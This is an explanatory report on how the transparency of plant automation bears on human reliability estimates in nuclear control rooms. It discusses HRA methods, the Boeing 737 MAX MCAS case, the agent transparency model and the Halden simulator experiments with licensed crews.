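# Automation transparency as a factor in human reliability estimates for control rooms

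## How an operator's chance of failure is estimated

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a risk assessment that identifies how people can fail at safety tasks and estimates how likely each failure is. Nuclear regulators and plant owners are among its main users. An analyst adjusts the estimate for a task, such as starting a pump after an alarm, to account for the conditions under which people do it, including how much time they have, how recently they trained for it and how good their displays are. One such condition is automation transparency, the degree to which operators can see the automation's responsibilities, goals, activities, inner workings and effects.

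### The crew in the control room

*Human Factors for Advanced Reactors* describes the usual American arrangement, in which several licensed operators run a large nuclear plant from its main control room under a shift supervisor, with support from field operators elsewhere on the site. Job titles and crew sizes vary between countries. Commonly, one operator handles the reactor and its cooling system, another handles the turbine and the water supply to the steam generators, and the supervisor directs the use of procedures and makes the larger decisions. Field operators work the valves and breakers that can't be operated from the control room.

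A risk analyst treats the people in the control room as one team. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out this convention in its human reliability analysis (HRA) method, the *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022. Supervision and checking by colleagues count as part of how the crew notices and understands things, so a second operator who catches a misread gauge in time has prevented the failure. Field operators generally count as a separate team because they may have their own task goals.

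In normal operation, the crew monitors and adjusts the plant, oversees tests and maintenance, and keeps the plant within its licensed limits. Startup and shutdown require more manual work. In *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)*, a study for the Swedish regulator, Blackett, Olson and Langerak Tottie (2026) mention manual diagnostic checks and manual synchronisation of the generator with the grid.

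An accident changes what operators have to do. A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, and that heat has to be removed. If the shutdown was automatic, operators have to recognise that it happened, watch the important readings and verify that the safety systems are working. If the accident requires them to intervene, they must find the relevant readings, diagnose the situation using their training and procedures, decide what to do, and give orders to other operators or commands to the automation. Blackett and colleagues take this division of work from an Idaho National Laboratory study, and it is a fair outline of what an analyst later has to examine for possible failures.

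### The automation they work with

Even an old control room contains a lot of automation, most of it small and local. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, a report of three simulator studies with licensed crews, lists interlocks, controllers, limitations, protections and automatic programs as component-level automation.

| Kind of automation | What it does | Example |
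|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Blocks an action until certain conditions hold | A pump will not start while its inlet valve is shut |
| Controller | Keeps a measured value near a target | A valve opens and closes to hold the water level in a steam generator |
| Limitation | Steps in before the plant reaches a safety limit | Reactor power drops after one of the feedwater pumps stops |
| Protection | Acts when a value crosses a safety limit | Control rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction |
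| Automatic program | Runs a fixed sequence | A standby pump and its valves start in the right order |
| Automated procedure | Carries out the steps of a procedure that the crew would otherwise follow | The system checks a pressure, opens a valve and moves to the next step |
| Advisory system | Gives a diagnosis or recommendation and leaves the action to the crew | A program flags a probable leak |

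Component-level automation is easy to overlook. When an operator presses "start" and gets no response, the cause may be a broken pump or an interlock working as designed, and the operator should respond differently to each. Automated procedures raise a different difficulty because they take over work the crew used to do. Designers call this agent-oriented automation when the interface presents it to the crew as an actor. Blackett and colleagues expect automated start-up and shutdown sequences in advanced reactors to include hold points, where the sequence pauses until an operator authorises it to continue. To decide whether to authorise it, the operator needs to know what the automation has done and what it will do next.

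### From doing the work to supervising it

New reactor designs automate much more of the operator's work. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, July 2026) describes this change. Both are human factors psychologists in the NRC's research office, writing in their own names. For decades, operators built their skill by working analog controls and reading local indicators, with vibration and sound as extra clues. In advanced reactors, they will supervise highly automated systems through digital interfaces and may perform few manual actions in routine operation. They will have hardly any physical cues, so they will depend on how clearly the displays show the state of the plant. Morrow and Hughes Green include transparent automation behaviour among the things that keep operators aware of that state.

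They also list what can go wrong. Long quiet periods may end in a sudden spike of mental effort. They expect this pattern, which already occurs in present plants, to become more pronounced. Operators may trust the automation too much or too little. They may mistake the mode a system is in, act on the wrong reactor unit, or miss a cue on a crowded screen. Skills that the crew needs only in rare events decay from lack of use.

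None of this has been measured, and collecting measurements will take time. Using 2024 figures, Blackett and colleagues, who studied small modular reactors (factory-built units of up to 300 megawatts), counted only two commercial ones in operation, in China and Russia. Most of what analysts know about human reliability in nuclear plants comes from manual work in a control room that serves a single reactor.

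*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), written by NRC staff, quotes a 1983 report that already described people moving from continuous control to supervision. Blackett and colleagues go back to 1951, when Paul Fitts drew up a well-known list of what people and machines each do better. Fitts cautioned against "assuming that men can successfully monitor complex automatic machines" and take over when they break down.

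Designers now want to take automation further, and the rules they work under have changed. In 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a licensing rule for advanced reactors. Morrow and Hughes Green explain that it separates plants that may need operators to interact with their systems during an event from plants whose systems can handle the event without them. The supporting guidance is not yet complete. The index of the NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) lists a letter on autonomous operations from May 2026 and another, on dividing functions between people and machines, that had no publication date as of late August.

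A design that needs no operator action can still leave operators with plenty to do. NuScale, an American reactor developer, states that its plant needs no operator action for 72 hours after any accident the design must withstand. Blackett and colleagues take such statements to mean that the safety case does not rely on human action during that time. Somebody will probably still check that the automatic systems have started and that the cooling pools stay full, and will have to step in if not. People can also make errors before an accident begins. For example, a technician may disable a safety system by leaving it isolated after a test, and such an error may matter more in a plant that relies on automatic systems than it does today. HRA has concentrated on errors made after an accident starts, when an operator's view of the automation matters most directly.

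### The failure as an event in the risk model

A plant's risk model, or probabilistic risk assessment, traces how an initial disturbance could lead to reactor core damage. The sequence of events branches at each point where something could work or fail. Most of the failures are in equipment, but some are human errors.

The risk model represents a failure by people as a human failure event. CESS (2026), a Chinese standard for analysing human errors at nuclear plants, defines this as a basic event in which a component, system or function fails or becomes unavailable because people did not act or acted wrongly. A typical label is "Operators fail to start backup cooling". The human error probability is the estimated chance that such an event occurs in a given situation. In training slides, the NRC divides the analyst's work into three phases: identify the possible errors, build them into the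 overall risk model, and estimate their probabilities.

An invented plant shows the arithmetic. Suppose that it loses its normal supply of water to the steam generators once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 per year. An automatic program should then start a standby pump, and it fails once in a thousand demands. If it fails, the crew has half an hour to start the pump by hand, and the analyst puts the human error probability at 0.01, or one failure in a hundred such occasions. The frequency of the whole sequence is

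0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year,

or once in a million years.

The value of 0.01 has to describe a crew whose automation has already failed, so how well that crew would start the same pump during routine operation is irrelevant.

It also describes a crew under particular conditions. A performance-influencing factor is a condition, such as time pressure or display quality, that raises or lowers a human error probability; older methods usually call it a performance-shaping factor. Suppose now that the display shows only that the standby pump is in automatic mode, and gives no sign of whether the program has run. The analyst judges that this makes failure five times as likely and applies a multiplier of 5:

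0.01 × 5 = 0.05.

The crew now fails one time in twenty, and the sequence occurs once in 200,000 years, although no equipment has become less reliable. Real methods are more elaborate than a single multiplication, partly because applying a few multipliers to a large base value can give a probability above 1. IDHEAS-ECA has twenty factors, including one for the transparency of systems and of instrumentation and control to personnel. It also adds a separate probability that the crew runs out of time.

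The calculation is harder when one sequence contains two human failure events, because the first can make the second more likely. If the crew had a second way to restore cooling, also with an error probability of 0.01, two independent failures would have a joint probability of 0.0001. But a crew that believes the pump is running has no reason to try the second way either. In the extreme case, the first failure makes the second certain, and the joint probability stays at 0.01, a hundred times higher. NRC analysts therefore examine this dependency separately, and a misleading display is an obvious possible cause of it.

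### What it means to give credit

Credit is a reduction in the estimated human error probability that an analyst grants when someone claims a favourable condition and supports the claim. (Risk analysts also speak of crediting an action when they rely on the crew to perform it in the model.) The owner of the example plant might install a new display that shows each step of the automatic program, and ask the analyst to remove the multiplier of 5. The estimate would then fall from 0.05 to 0.01. The owner could go further and argue that the display makes the crew perform better than in the base case, and ask for a multiplier of 0.5, which would give 0.005.

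The lower number is correct if the display helps that much. But if crews still fail one time in twenty, the risk model understates the frequency of this sequence by a factor of five on the first request and ten on the second. The plant then looks safer than it is, and daily operation will not reveal the mistake, because the event is so rare that the plant will almost certainly close before anyone can count failures.

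NRC staff use risk models that include these estimates when they review requests to change a plant's licence, judge how serious an inspection finding is, or evaluate an event at a plant. HRA results also help designers identify the human actions that need the most care, so an action whose failure probability is set too low may not get extra training and better displays. In the guidance for IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC warns that an analyst who skips the systematic study of the scenario may understate the difficulties the crew faces and so underestimate the risk, or may count the same difficulty twice. Double counting makes the plant look worse than it is, and money then goes to the wrong repairs.

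### From the display to the number

A display can lower the probability of error only through its effect on the crew, and the invented plant illustrates each step. The screen shows, or fails to show, that the automatic program stopped halfway. From that, the operator forms a belief about whether water is flowing. The belief affects whether anybody notices the failure, since an operator who thinks the pump is running may blame a falling water level on a faulty gauge. Once someone notices, the crew still has to find the cause and start the pump before the half hour is over. The analyst assigns a probability to the success or failure of this whole sequence.

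Few people in the field dispute that the design of interfaces and automation is connected to how reliably operators perform. The International Atomic Energy Agency warns in *Human Factors Engineering Aspects of Instrumentation and Control System Design* (2021) that poorly planned or designed interfaces can reduce human reliability. The NRC has studied degraded digital controls and displays because their failure could affect operators' performance and therefore plant safety. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) argue in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that plants can benefit from automation only if operators can understand and predict what it does.

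The strength of the connection is much less certain, because any step in it can fail. Operators may ignore a good display, understand the automation well but overlook its failure, or notice the failure with only five minutes left for a task that takes ten. An experiment showing that a new display improves understanding is therefore evidence for only one step. To justify lowering the estimate from 0.05 to 0.01, an analyst also needs some reason to believe that crews with that display notice the failure more often and get the pump running in time.

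## What it means for automation to be transparent

Designers use "transparent" in two opposite senses. In human factors research, automation is transparent when operators can see its inner workings. Engineers in teleoperation, computer networks and mobile communications call a technology transparent when users focus on the task and forget the technology is there. For example, someone steering a good remote arm feels that they are gripping the object themselves. Adding a readout of the arm's motors would make it more transparent in the first sense but less transparent in the second.

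"Transparent" can mean that personnel see into the automation or that they see through it without noticing it. Human reliability analysis (HRA) uses the first meaning. The factor in IDHEAS-ECA concerns how transparent systems are to personnel, so automation that runs unnoticed gives an analyst a reason to consider a higher error probability, even if the automation is excellent. A vendor who describes a controller as "transparent to the operator" may mean that the operator will never notice it, and an analyst could mistakenly give credit for that description. In a 2020 report for Idaho National Laboratory, Skraaning and colleagues distinguish the two meanings and suggest the word "apparency" for seeing into, though they still use "transparency" through most of the report.

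Human factors researchers disagree about whether transparency belongs to the interface or the operator. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a quality of the interface. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017) defines it as the operator's awareness of what the automation is doing and intends to do. Human reliability analysts need to keep the two apart because they can inspect a display before an accident but have to predict what the crew will understand from it. "Automation awareness" is a good name for the crew's understanding. In *Exploring Automation Awareness in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, Laitio, Savioja and Lappalainen (2013) describe it as perceiving the automation's status, understanding what it means for the plant and estimating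 what comes next. They expect it to show in whether operators can act on the automation when the situation calls for it.

### What a display can disclose

In the earlier example, a controller holds the water level in a steam generator. If the pipe between its feedwater valve and the generator develops a slow leak, the controller makes up for the lost water by opening the valve further, and the level stays on target. A seeing-into display could show the following (the figures are invented).

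| Disclosure | What the display shows |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | The controller, in automatic mode, has charge of the feedwater valve |
| Goal | Hold the level at 50 percent |
| Current activity | The valve is 85 percent open and still opening; 60 percent is usual at this power |
| Reasons | The level keeps dipping below the target |
| Limits | The controller reads one level sensor and can add no more water once the valve is fully open |
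| Expected effects | The valve will be fully open in twelve minutes, and the level will then fall |

An operator who sees only the level will read 50 percent for twelve minutes and then watch it drop. An attentive operator who can also see the valve position can spot trouble much earlier, and the forecast shows how long they have.

Which row is important depends on the fault. If the level sensor drifts and reads too high, the controller cuts the flow until the reading returns to 50 percent, while the true level falls. The goal, activity and forecast all look normal because they rely on the same bad reading. Only the row about the single sensor gives the operator a reason to compare the level with other instruments. Bhaskara gives a similar example from Joseph Lyons's work on robots, in which an operator who knows that a robot combines satellite images with ground sensors can better judge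 its output after someone has compromised the sensors.

There is no fixed list of what automation must make visible to be transparent. Skraaning and colleagues add capabilities and performance to their list, and say they have had to update their definition as they found new expectations in the literature.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when a crew has almost none of this information. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher, which made the nose more likely to pitch up too steeply. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

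In both accidents, a faulty sensor signal activated MCAS shortly after takeoff, and the software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. In *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*, the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records that 189 people on board died in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019, 346 in total.

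The Lion Air pilots lacked basic information about the automation as well as a good display. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* reports that, according to Indonesian investigators, neither the flight manual nor the crew's training included MCAS. The crew therefore had no way to know even that an automatic system had a responsibility there, which is the first row of the table above.

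Boeing mocked up a warning light for MCAS in 2012 but later dropped it, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. An internal email from May 2014 discussed whether to announce an MCAS failure to the crew, and rated the failure "minor" with an announcement and "major" without one. Boeing's engineers were thus rating the fault's severity according to what the pilots would see, which is close to the reasoning behind a transparency factor.

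However, the light might not have saved either aircraft, because Boeing meant it to come on if MCAS failed to activate, and in both accidents MCAS activated when it should not have. Pilots would at least have learned from the light that the system existed. A useful display would also have had to show that MCAS was moving the stabilizer and the data it was acting on.

Skraaning and colleagues read the case as a deliberate move from seeing-into to seeing-through design, approved by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The House staff also found a commercial motive. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might require more certification work and pilot training. In March 2016, hours after senior managers approved a redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The House staff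 concede that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators, but accuse the company of downplaying it.

The Ethiopian crash is a less clear example of hidden automation because Boeing had given all operators information about the system four months earlier. For that reason, the NTSB called the Ethiopian investigators' finding about missing documentation misleading. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* adds that regulators had ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions, though without formal training, and that the NTSB believed the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. But a written bulletin is a poor substitute for a display that identifies the active system while alarms are sounding.

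Boeing's safety assessments had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an unwanted control input. In HRA terms, the company had taken credit for a prompt response without adequate support. It had a warning in 2012, when one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator test and found the result "catastrophic". According to House staff, Boeing never shared this with the FAA. The NTSB asked for assessments that consider how all the alerts in the cockpit affect recognition and response, and for better ways to check assumptions about pilot response.

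### When it is better to hide the automation

Skraaning and colleagues treat the 737 MAX as a caution about seeing-through design, not a refutation of it. Their counter-example is electronic stability control in cars, which silently corrects a loss of traction during braking or steering. They credit it with saving thousands of lives a year worldwide and see little technical reason to show drivers its inner workings. A driver in a skid has no time to study a display and would have little to decide even with one.

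The two systems differ partly in what happens after a fault. Pilots had to counteract MCAS themselves when its sensor failed, so Boeing's design depended on people it had kept uninformed. Skraaning and colleagues speculate that MCAS might have been safe to hide if it had required consistent signals from several sensors, and if maintenance and the rest of the cockpit had been better. For an analyst judging whether automation can be hidden, the crew's role after a failure is therefore a better guide than the automation's record in normal use. A system is a poor candidate for hiding if the risk model contains a human failure event for taking over from it. This is a rule of thumb, and Skraaning and colleagues found no established guidance on how to choose between the two designs.

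Designers have to choose what to show, because showing everything can overwhelm operators. The level controller alone filled six rows, and a large plant has many controllers and interlocks. Skraaning and colleagues expect that a radical seeing-into approach to advanced automation would almost certainly overload operators, and they cite a 2009 Halden experiment in which this approach distracted operators from their main tasks.

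### The agent transparency model

The best-known guide to that choice comes from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, where Chen and colleagues were working on robots and software agents for soldiers. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model borrows its structure from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. The Army model sorts the information that an interface should give about an agent into three levels:

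- **Level 1** covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. The level controller is in automatic, aims for 50 percent and is opening the valve.
- **Level 2** covers its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account. It is opening the valve because the level keeps dipping, and it can go no further than fully open.
- **Level 3** covers its projections, with the chance of success and the uncertainty. The valve will be fully open in about twelve minutes, give or take three.

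In Endsley's theory the levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues do not require this of an interface. They suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues want operators' trust to be calibrated, meaning that it matches the automation's actual reliability and leads them to accept good advice and override bad advice. They state that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an interface that reveals unreliable automation should lower it. They also expect workload to rise because operators have more to read, although integrated graphics and ready-made forecasts may offset some of the increase.

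### How the model has performed in tests

By 2020 there were enough experiments for Skraaning and colleagues to check how well the model had performed on each outcome. Bhaskara had reviewed most of the same early studies three years earlier, so where the two reviews agree, their agreement rests largely on the same data.

Task performance has the better evidence, along with trust. Bhaskara found that operators generally performed better when the interface showed an agent's reasoning. In two of the studies, though, adding still more information made them worse. Skraaning and colleagues likewise report improvements that sometimes follow the model's levels and sometimes do not. (Julia Wright and colleagues, who ran several of these experiments, also studied whether an agent's stated reasons make operators complacent, a matter that bears on how operators notice failures.)

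The workload results are mostly weak and statistically insignificant. Guznov and colleagues found large effects when people supervised a robot following a path, but only on some dimensions of workload. Chen and colleagues had expected workload to rise, so the lack of a clear increase is mildly good news for designers. But it is weak evidence about control rooms with many automatic systems, where operators have more to read in total.

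Findings on trust are sometimes strong but inconsistent. Bhaskara contrasts an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, in which trust rose only when the interface also displayed uncertainty, with one by Selkowitz and colleagues, in which displaying the agent's reasoning raised trust and adding uncertainty information had no further effect. A higher average trust rating would be hard to interpret anyway, because the model implies that studies should measure whether people trust the agent more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

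The evidence is most limited for situation awareness, although the model is named after it. Three of the publications contain no results on situation awareness. Selkowitz and colleagues found several of the predicted improvements, which Skraaning and colleagues describe as small, but these disappeared when the interface included uncertainty information. Guznov and colleagues found no effect.

The design of the test displays makes these results harder to interpret. An experiment can test whether a model's levels help operators only if each display contains the information the model assigns to its level. Skraaning and colleagues found displays in which information belonging to one level appeared at another, or at two levels at once. Even interfaces from the laboratory that created the model differed from one another. Suppose one team puts the level controller's twelve-minute forecast in its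 level 2 display and another team keeps it for level 3. If the first team then finds no gain from level 3, the forecast may be useless, or the operators may already have had it at level 2. Pooling the two experiments would not settle the question, because "level 2" refers to a different display in each. Skraaning and colleagues would also have liked a baseline condition to compare the levels against.

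They conclude that it would be premature to treat the model as validated. A more recent review in *Safety Science*, *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* (2024), analysed fourteen empirical papers and again describes varied definitions and mixed results. It finds that researchers are moving from displays that always show a great deal to ones that adapt to the operator's needs. The model is useful as a checklist for a display, but none of this work gives an HRA analyst a multiplier. The experiments behind the model come almost entirely from military command and control, and the nearest evidence for a control room comes from the Halden simulator. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports benefits there for component-level automation, but not for automated procedures.

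### When nobody can see all the way in

The discussion so far applies to automation whose workings a designer can disclose, where the only decision is how much to show. A level controller is one example, because an engineer can write down its logic. Disclosure may not be possible with machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from data. Skraaning and colleagues therefore distinguish three depths of operator comprehension.

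A glass box design gives operators full comprehension, a deep functional understanding of how the automation works, but not necessarily control over it. A translucent box gives them attainable comprehension, a simplified rationale for the decisions of an otherwise opaque system. A black box gives them minimal comprehension because the automation is invisible to them, as in a seeing-through design. Some automation is hidden because even its developers cannot follow it. Engineers may completely understand other automation, such as fly-by-wire controls in aircraft, but hide it because they consider it robust enough.

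Developers can help people understand a machine-learning system by building a model that is interpretable by design, or by building a more complex model and explaining its outputs afterwards, which is called post hoc explanation. For example, an interpretable program for detecting leaks might issue a warning when feedwater flow exceeds steam flow by more than 5 percent for ten minutes while the level stays steady. The operator can read this rule, check each value and see when the rule would fail. A neural network with thousands of internal weights has no such rule to read, but the developer can add a second calculation that ranks the readings that most influenced the warning, or one that approximates the network with a simpler model.

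That second calculation is separate from the warning and may be inaccurate even when the warning is correct. An operator who sees "feedwater flow" at the top of the ranking knows where to look, but does not know how the network used the reading or what would have changed its answer. Interpretable models avoid this problem but may be less capable. Skraaning and colleagues observe that smarter systems have so far tended to be harder to understand. They also point out that researchers first developed both approaches for people who build AI systems and only later considered end users. An explanation that helps a programmer find a bug may be of little use to a shift supervisor with half an hour to restore cooling.

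Skraaning and colleagues think the nuclear industry may have to develop transparency to the depth of attainable comprehension, which they say is meant to let operators justify and build trust in the automation's decisions. This purpose is in tension with the Army model's aim, because a simplified rationale could build trust just as well when the decision is wrong. Experiments on reliance are needed to show how people respond to such explanations. In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues had found no explicit method for designing a translucent box, and suggested that designers might start from relationships in which people already work with partners they partly understand, such as that between a rider and a horse.

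## Halden simulator experiments on transparent automation

The main experiments on transparency in nuclear control rooms come from one laboratory in Halden, Norway, where licensed crews have run simulated plants using displays with different amounts of information about the automation. The researchers found that transparency helped with component-level automation but not with automated procedures.

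### The laboratory

Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) hosts the Halden Man-Machine Laboratory (HAMMLAB). Blackett dates it to 1983, when growing interest in human factors had created a need for a full-scope control room simulator, one that reproduces the whole plant rather than a single system. The laboratory belonged to the Halden Reactor Project, which nuclear organisations in 20 countries were jointly funding around 2002, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Virtual projects at Halden*. The project's human factors programme ended in 2020, and a successor has continued the work since 2021.

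Around 2002 the laboratory had three simulators. The oldest modelled the Loviisa plant in Finland, and the two newer ones modelled a Swedish boiling water reactor and a Westinghouse-type pressurised water reactor. The crew worked at two operator stations and a supervisor station, with a large interactive overview display. IFE (2021) describes a gallery from which the experiment team controls the scenario, watches the crew and evaluates its performance. The team can record sound, video, eye movements, the state of the plant and every operator action. IFE has software that can play back all of these recordings together, except the eye movements.

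In such an experiment on the invented plant from earlier, the researchers start the simulator at full power and let the crew settle in. They then cut off the normal water supply to the steam generators and make the automatic program for the standby pump stop halfway. Some crews see an ordinary display and others see one that shows each step of the program. If the scenario is otherwise the same, the researchers can attribute a consistent difference between the groups to the display.

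The experimenters never have full control, however. In *Simulator-based Human Factors Studies Across 25 Years*, a history of the laboratory, Skjerve and Bye (2011) describe the conditions as highly realistic but only partially controlled. The experimenters choose the malfunction and its timing, but a crew that closes a valve two minutes early faces a slightly different plant from then on. Such differences between crews can easily hide a modest effect of the display.

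The realism matters because most experiments on automation use people who have never run a plant. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, examined the studies behind a well-known analysis of how the degree of automation affects performance. Only four of the 18 studies had participants other than students. Among the studies of complex work, they found little evidence for the effects that the whole set appeared to show. Their argument concerns the degree of automation rather than its transparency, but the same doubt applies to most of the transparency experiments discussed earlier, because a student who has practised for an afternoon may gain a lot from an explanation that a licensed operator doesn't need.

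### What the researchers measure

The laboratory measures several outcomes because a display may improve one and leave another unchanged. Gyrd Skraaning of IFE and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto, who reported the three transparency experiments, detailed their performance measures in a separate supplement.

Task performance is the measure closest to what a risk analyst wants. Process experts work through a scenario beforehand and define what a good crew should notice and do. The researchers then score each crew against that list. For the standby pump, an invented list might have five items of equal weight:

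1. Notice that the pump has not started.
2. Report this to the supervisor.
3. Find out why the automatic program stopped.
4. Start the pump by hand.
5. Confirm that water is reaching the steam generators.

A crew that does four of these scores 80 percent. The score depends on the experts' judgement of what belongs on the list, but it gives researchers far more information than a record of success or failure. It can also show where a display helped. A display that shows the program's steps should directly improve performance on item 3, and may improve performance on item 1 if someone is looking at the display.

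Response time is the delay between an event, such as the program stopping, and the crew detecting it or acting on it. Researchers commonly measure situation awareness by freezing the simulator, hiding the screens and asking operators how particular readings have been changing or will change next. They usually measure workload with a questionnaire. The Halden team also used ratings of how well the crew and the automation cooperated, since a crew may reach the right result while struggling to work with the automation throughout.

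These measures need not change together. Jamieson and Skraaning mention another Halden experiment, on procedure automation, that found no effect on task performance or workload but a large effect on situation awareness. A claim that a display "improves performance" therefore needs to specify the measure. Operators may understand the plant better without acting differently, and a faster response is useful only if it is correct.

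### Making interlocks and controllers visible

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* tests transparency, a long-standing rule of interface design. Designers expect transparency to help operators rely on automation more effectively, trust it more appropriately, understand it better and be more satisfied with it. These expected benefits do not include fewer human errors, although that would be a plausible consequence.

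In the first two experiments, licensed crews ran a full-scope simulator in which the researchers had made component-level automation visible. Component-level automation changes what the plant does, but operators may not notice it acting. Skraaning and Jamieson call this hidden automation influence and see transparency as a way to compensate for the harm it does.

A limitation is a good example because its effect resembles a fault. Suppose one of two feedwater pumps stops and a limitation reduces reactor power to match the remaining flow. An ordinary display shows power falling. An operator who doesn't know why may start looking for a problem in the reactor, or try without success to raise the power again. A transparent display could also show that the limitation is active, that the lost pump triggered it and that it will hold power at 60 percent. The operator can then leave the reactor alone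 and deal with the pump.

The results of both experiments appeared to validate the expected benefits for this kind of automation. "Appear to" is the authors' own wording, and that caution suits two experiments at one laboratory. But the finding fits how operators use the information. During a task, the crew needs to know why one pump won't start or one valve keeps moving, and a component-level display can show them when it affects their next action.

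The Halden results are evidence that the condition behind the transparency factor can affect licensed crews doing realistic work. They are more relevant to a control room than an experiment on military robots, even one with more participants. They also suggest which displays an analyst should ask about first. Automation that is invisible during normal operation may still determine whether a crew finds the reason for a failed start.

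### An earlier account of what may be the same experiments

*Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) describes two closely related experiments by Halden researchers. The experiments compared how licensed operators handled two types of automation malfunction with two interfaces. One interface explicitly showed the automatic system's activity in graphics and words. The other gave only implicit information, so operators had to work out what the automation was doing from its effects on the plant.

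In the level controller example from the previous section, an operator with implicit feedback sees the water level and the feedwater valve's position and has to infer that the controller is compensating for something. With explicit feedback, the display might add the message "Level controller opening valve to restore level". Both operators could in principle reach the same conclusion, but the one with implicit feedback has to notice a pattern while doing other work.

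Britt and colleagues measured "joint-system performance effectiveness", which is how well the crew and the automation performed together as a single system. Their first experiment showed no clear effect of the interface on this measure, but it identified specific changes the interface needed. Their second experiment showed a clear effect. They used the results to recommend how designers should provide explicit feedback.

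These are probably the experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson later reported as their first two. Both accounts describe two related experiments in which licensed operators used a full-scope simulator and the researchers varied how openly the interface showed the automation's activity. The later account could also plausibly have drawn on the 2002 experiments. They belonged to Halden's human-centred automation programme, and Nuclear Engineering International reported that the programme had run an experiment in 2001 and planned to combine the lessons from the whole series. Skraaning later wrote a chapter with Skjerve and two of her 2002 co-authors, Ray Saarni and Stine Strand, on whether operators and high-level automatic systems can work together. Skraaning (2024) states in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* that the Halden researchers statistically reanalysed their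 experiments from 1997 to 2010.

That evidence is circumstantial. The human-centred automation series may have included more than two experiments, and the reanalysis covered thirteen years of work. The descriptions also differ in emphasis. Britt and colleagues focus on automation malfunctions, while Skraaning and Jamieson emphasise the kinds of automation they made visible. The data are probably the same, but this has not been established.

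The amount of evidence depends on whether the two publications use the same data. If they do, the 2019 article is a better analysis of crews who had taken part by 2002, and the two publications do not count as separate confirmations. If the data differ, Halden has run four experiments on explicit feedback about automation, three with a favourable result and one without a clear effect on joint performance.

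If the data are the same, the first experiment showed no clear effect in the 2002 analysis but was part of an apparent validation in 2019. Both can be true. A combined measure of the crew and the automation may stay flat while the crew's own performance improves, because the automation contributes the same amount with either display. It may also average a gain in one place with a loss in another. Analysing task performance, response time and cooperation separately could reveal a benefit that the combined measure missed, as could a statistical method that better accounts for differences between crews and scenarios.

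There is a less flattering possibility. Researchers who return to old data with several measures have several chances to find a difference. With five independent measures, each tested so that chance alone gives a positive result one time in twenty, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower. A consistent pattern across measures would also be hard to explain by chance. Still, a benefit found in a reanalysis is weaker evidence than one the researchers predicted for a particular measure. The clear effect in the second experiment doesn't have this problem, because Britt and colleagues reported it at the time.

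The team tested an explicit interface and found no clear gain, then used what they learned to revise it and found a clear effect in the next experiment. The revisions may well have caused the improvement, although the second experiment may have differed in other ways. If so, adding information about automation was not enough to help the crews, and the researchers needed a round of testing to find a form that did.

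### Showing an agent that runs the procedures

The third experiment used much more powerful automation, which took control of the plant and carried out procedure steps. The researchers showed it to the crew in dedicated agent displays. The benefits found in the component experiments did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that developers should be careful about extending the transparency principle from component-level to agent-oriented automation.

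Jamieson almost certainly described this experiment in a talk in Oslo in April 2011. Johnsen (2011) reproduces the slides in *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, a collection of talks from a Norwegian human factors forum. The slides include no date for the test, but they describe a procedure agent with its own displays, developed at Halden by a team that included Skraaning and Jamieson. In their 2020 report, Skraaning and colleagues date the corresponding HAMMLAB experiment to 2009.

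In "Auto" mode, the agent, called Plant Automation, started up the plant towards a goal of 50 percent reactor power. In "Hand" mode it did nothing and the crew worked manually. If the agent met a problem in "Auto", it paused and kept the plant in its current state. The crew had to resolve the problem and press "Continue" before the agent resumed. In Jamieson's example, the agent had paused because of a fault in the seal steam, which keeps air from leaking into the turbine.

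The team designed two displays for it. An automation overview used circles to show the agent's status and the activities it planned to reach its goal. It also detailed the current action, including the status of individual steps and any alarms, and gave the crew some means of communicating with the agent. A plant status overview divided the start-up procedure into sectors so that operators could see how far the plant had progressed from cold start to full power.

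These displays showed the agent's goal, current activity and plans, which covered much of the Army's transparency model. Operators liked the displays and reported that they gave a good overview and helped with prediction. The displays also increased operators' trust in the automation.

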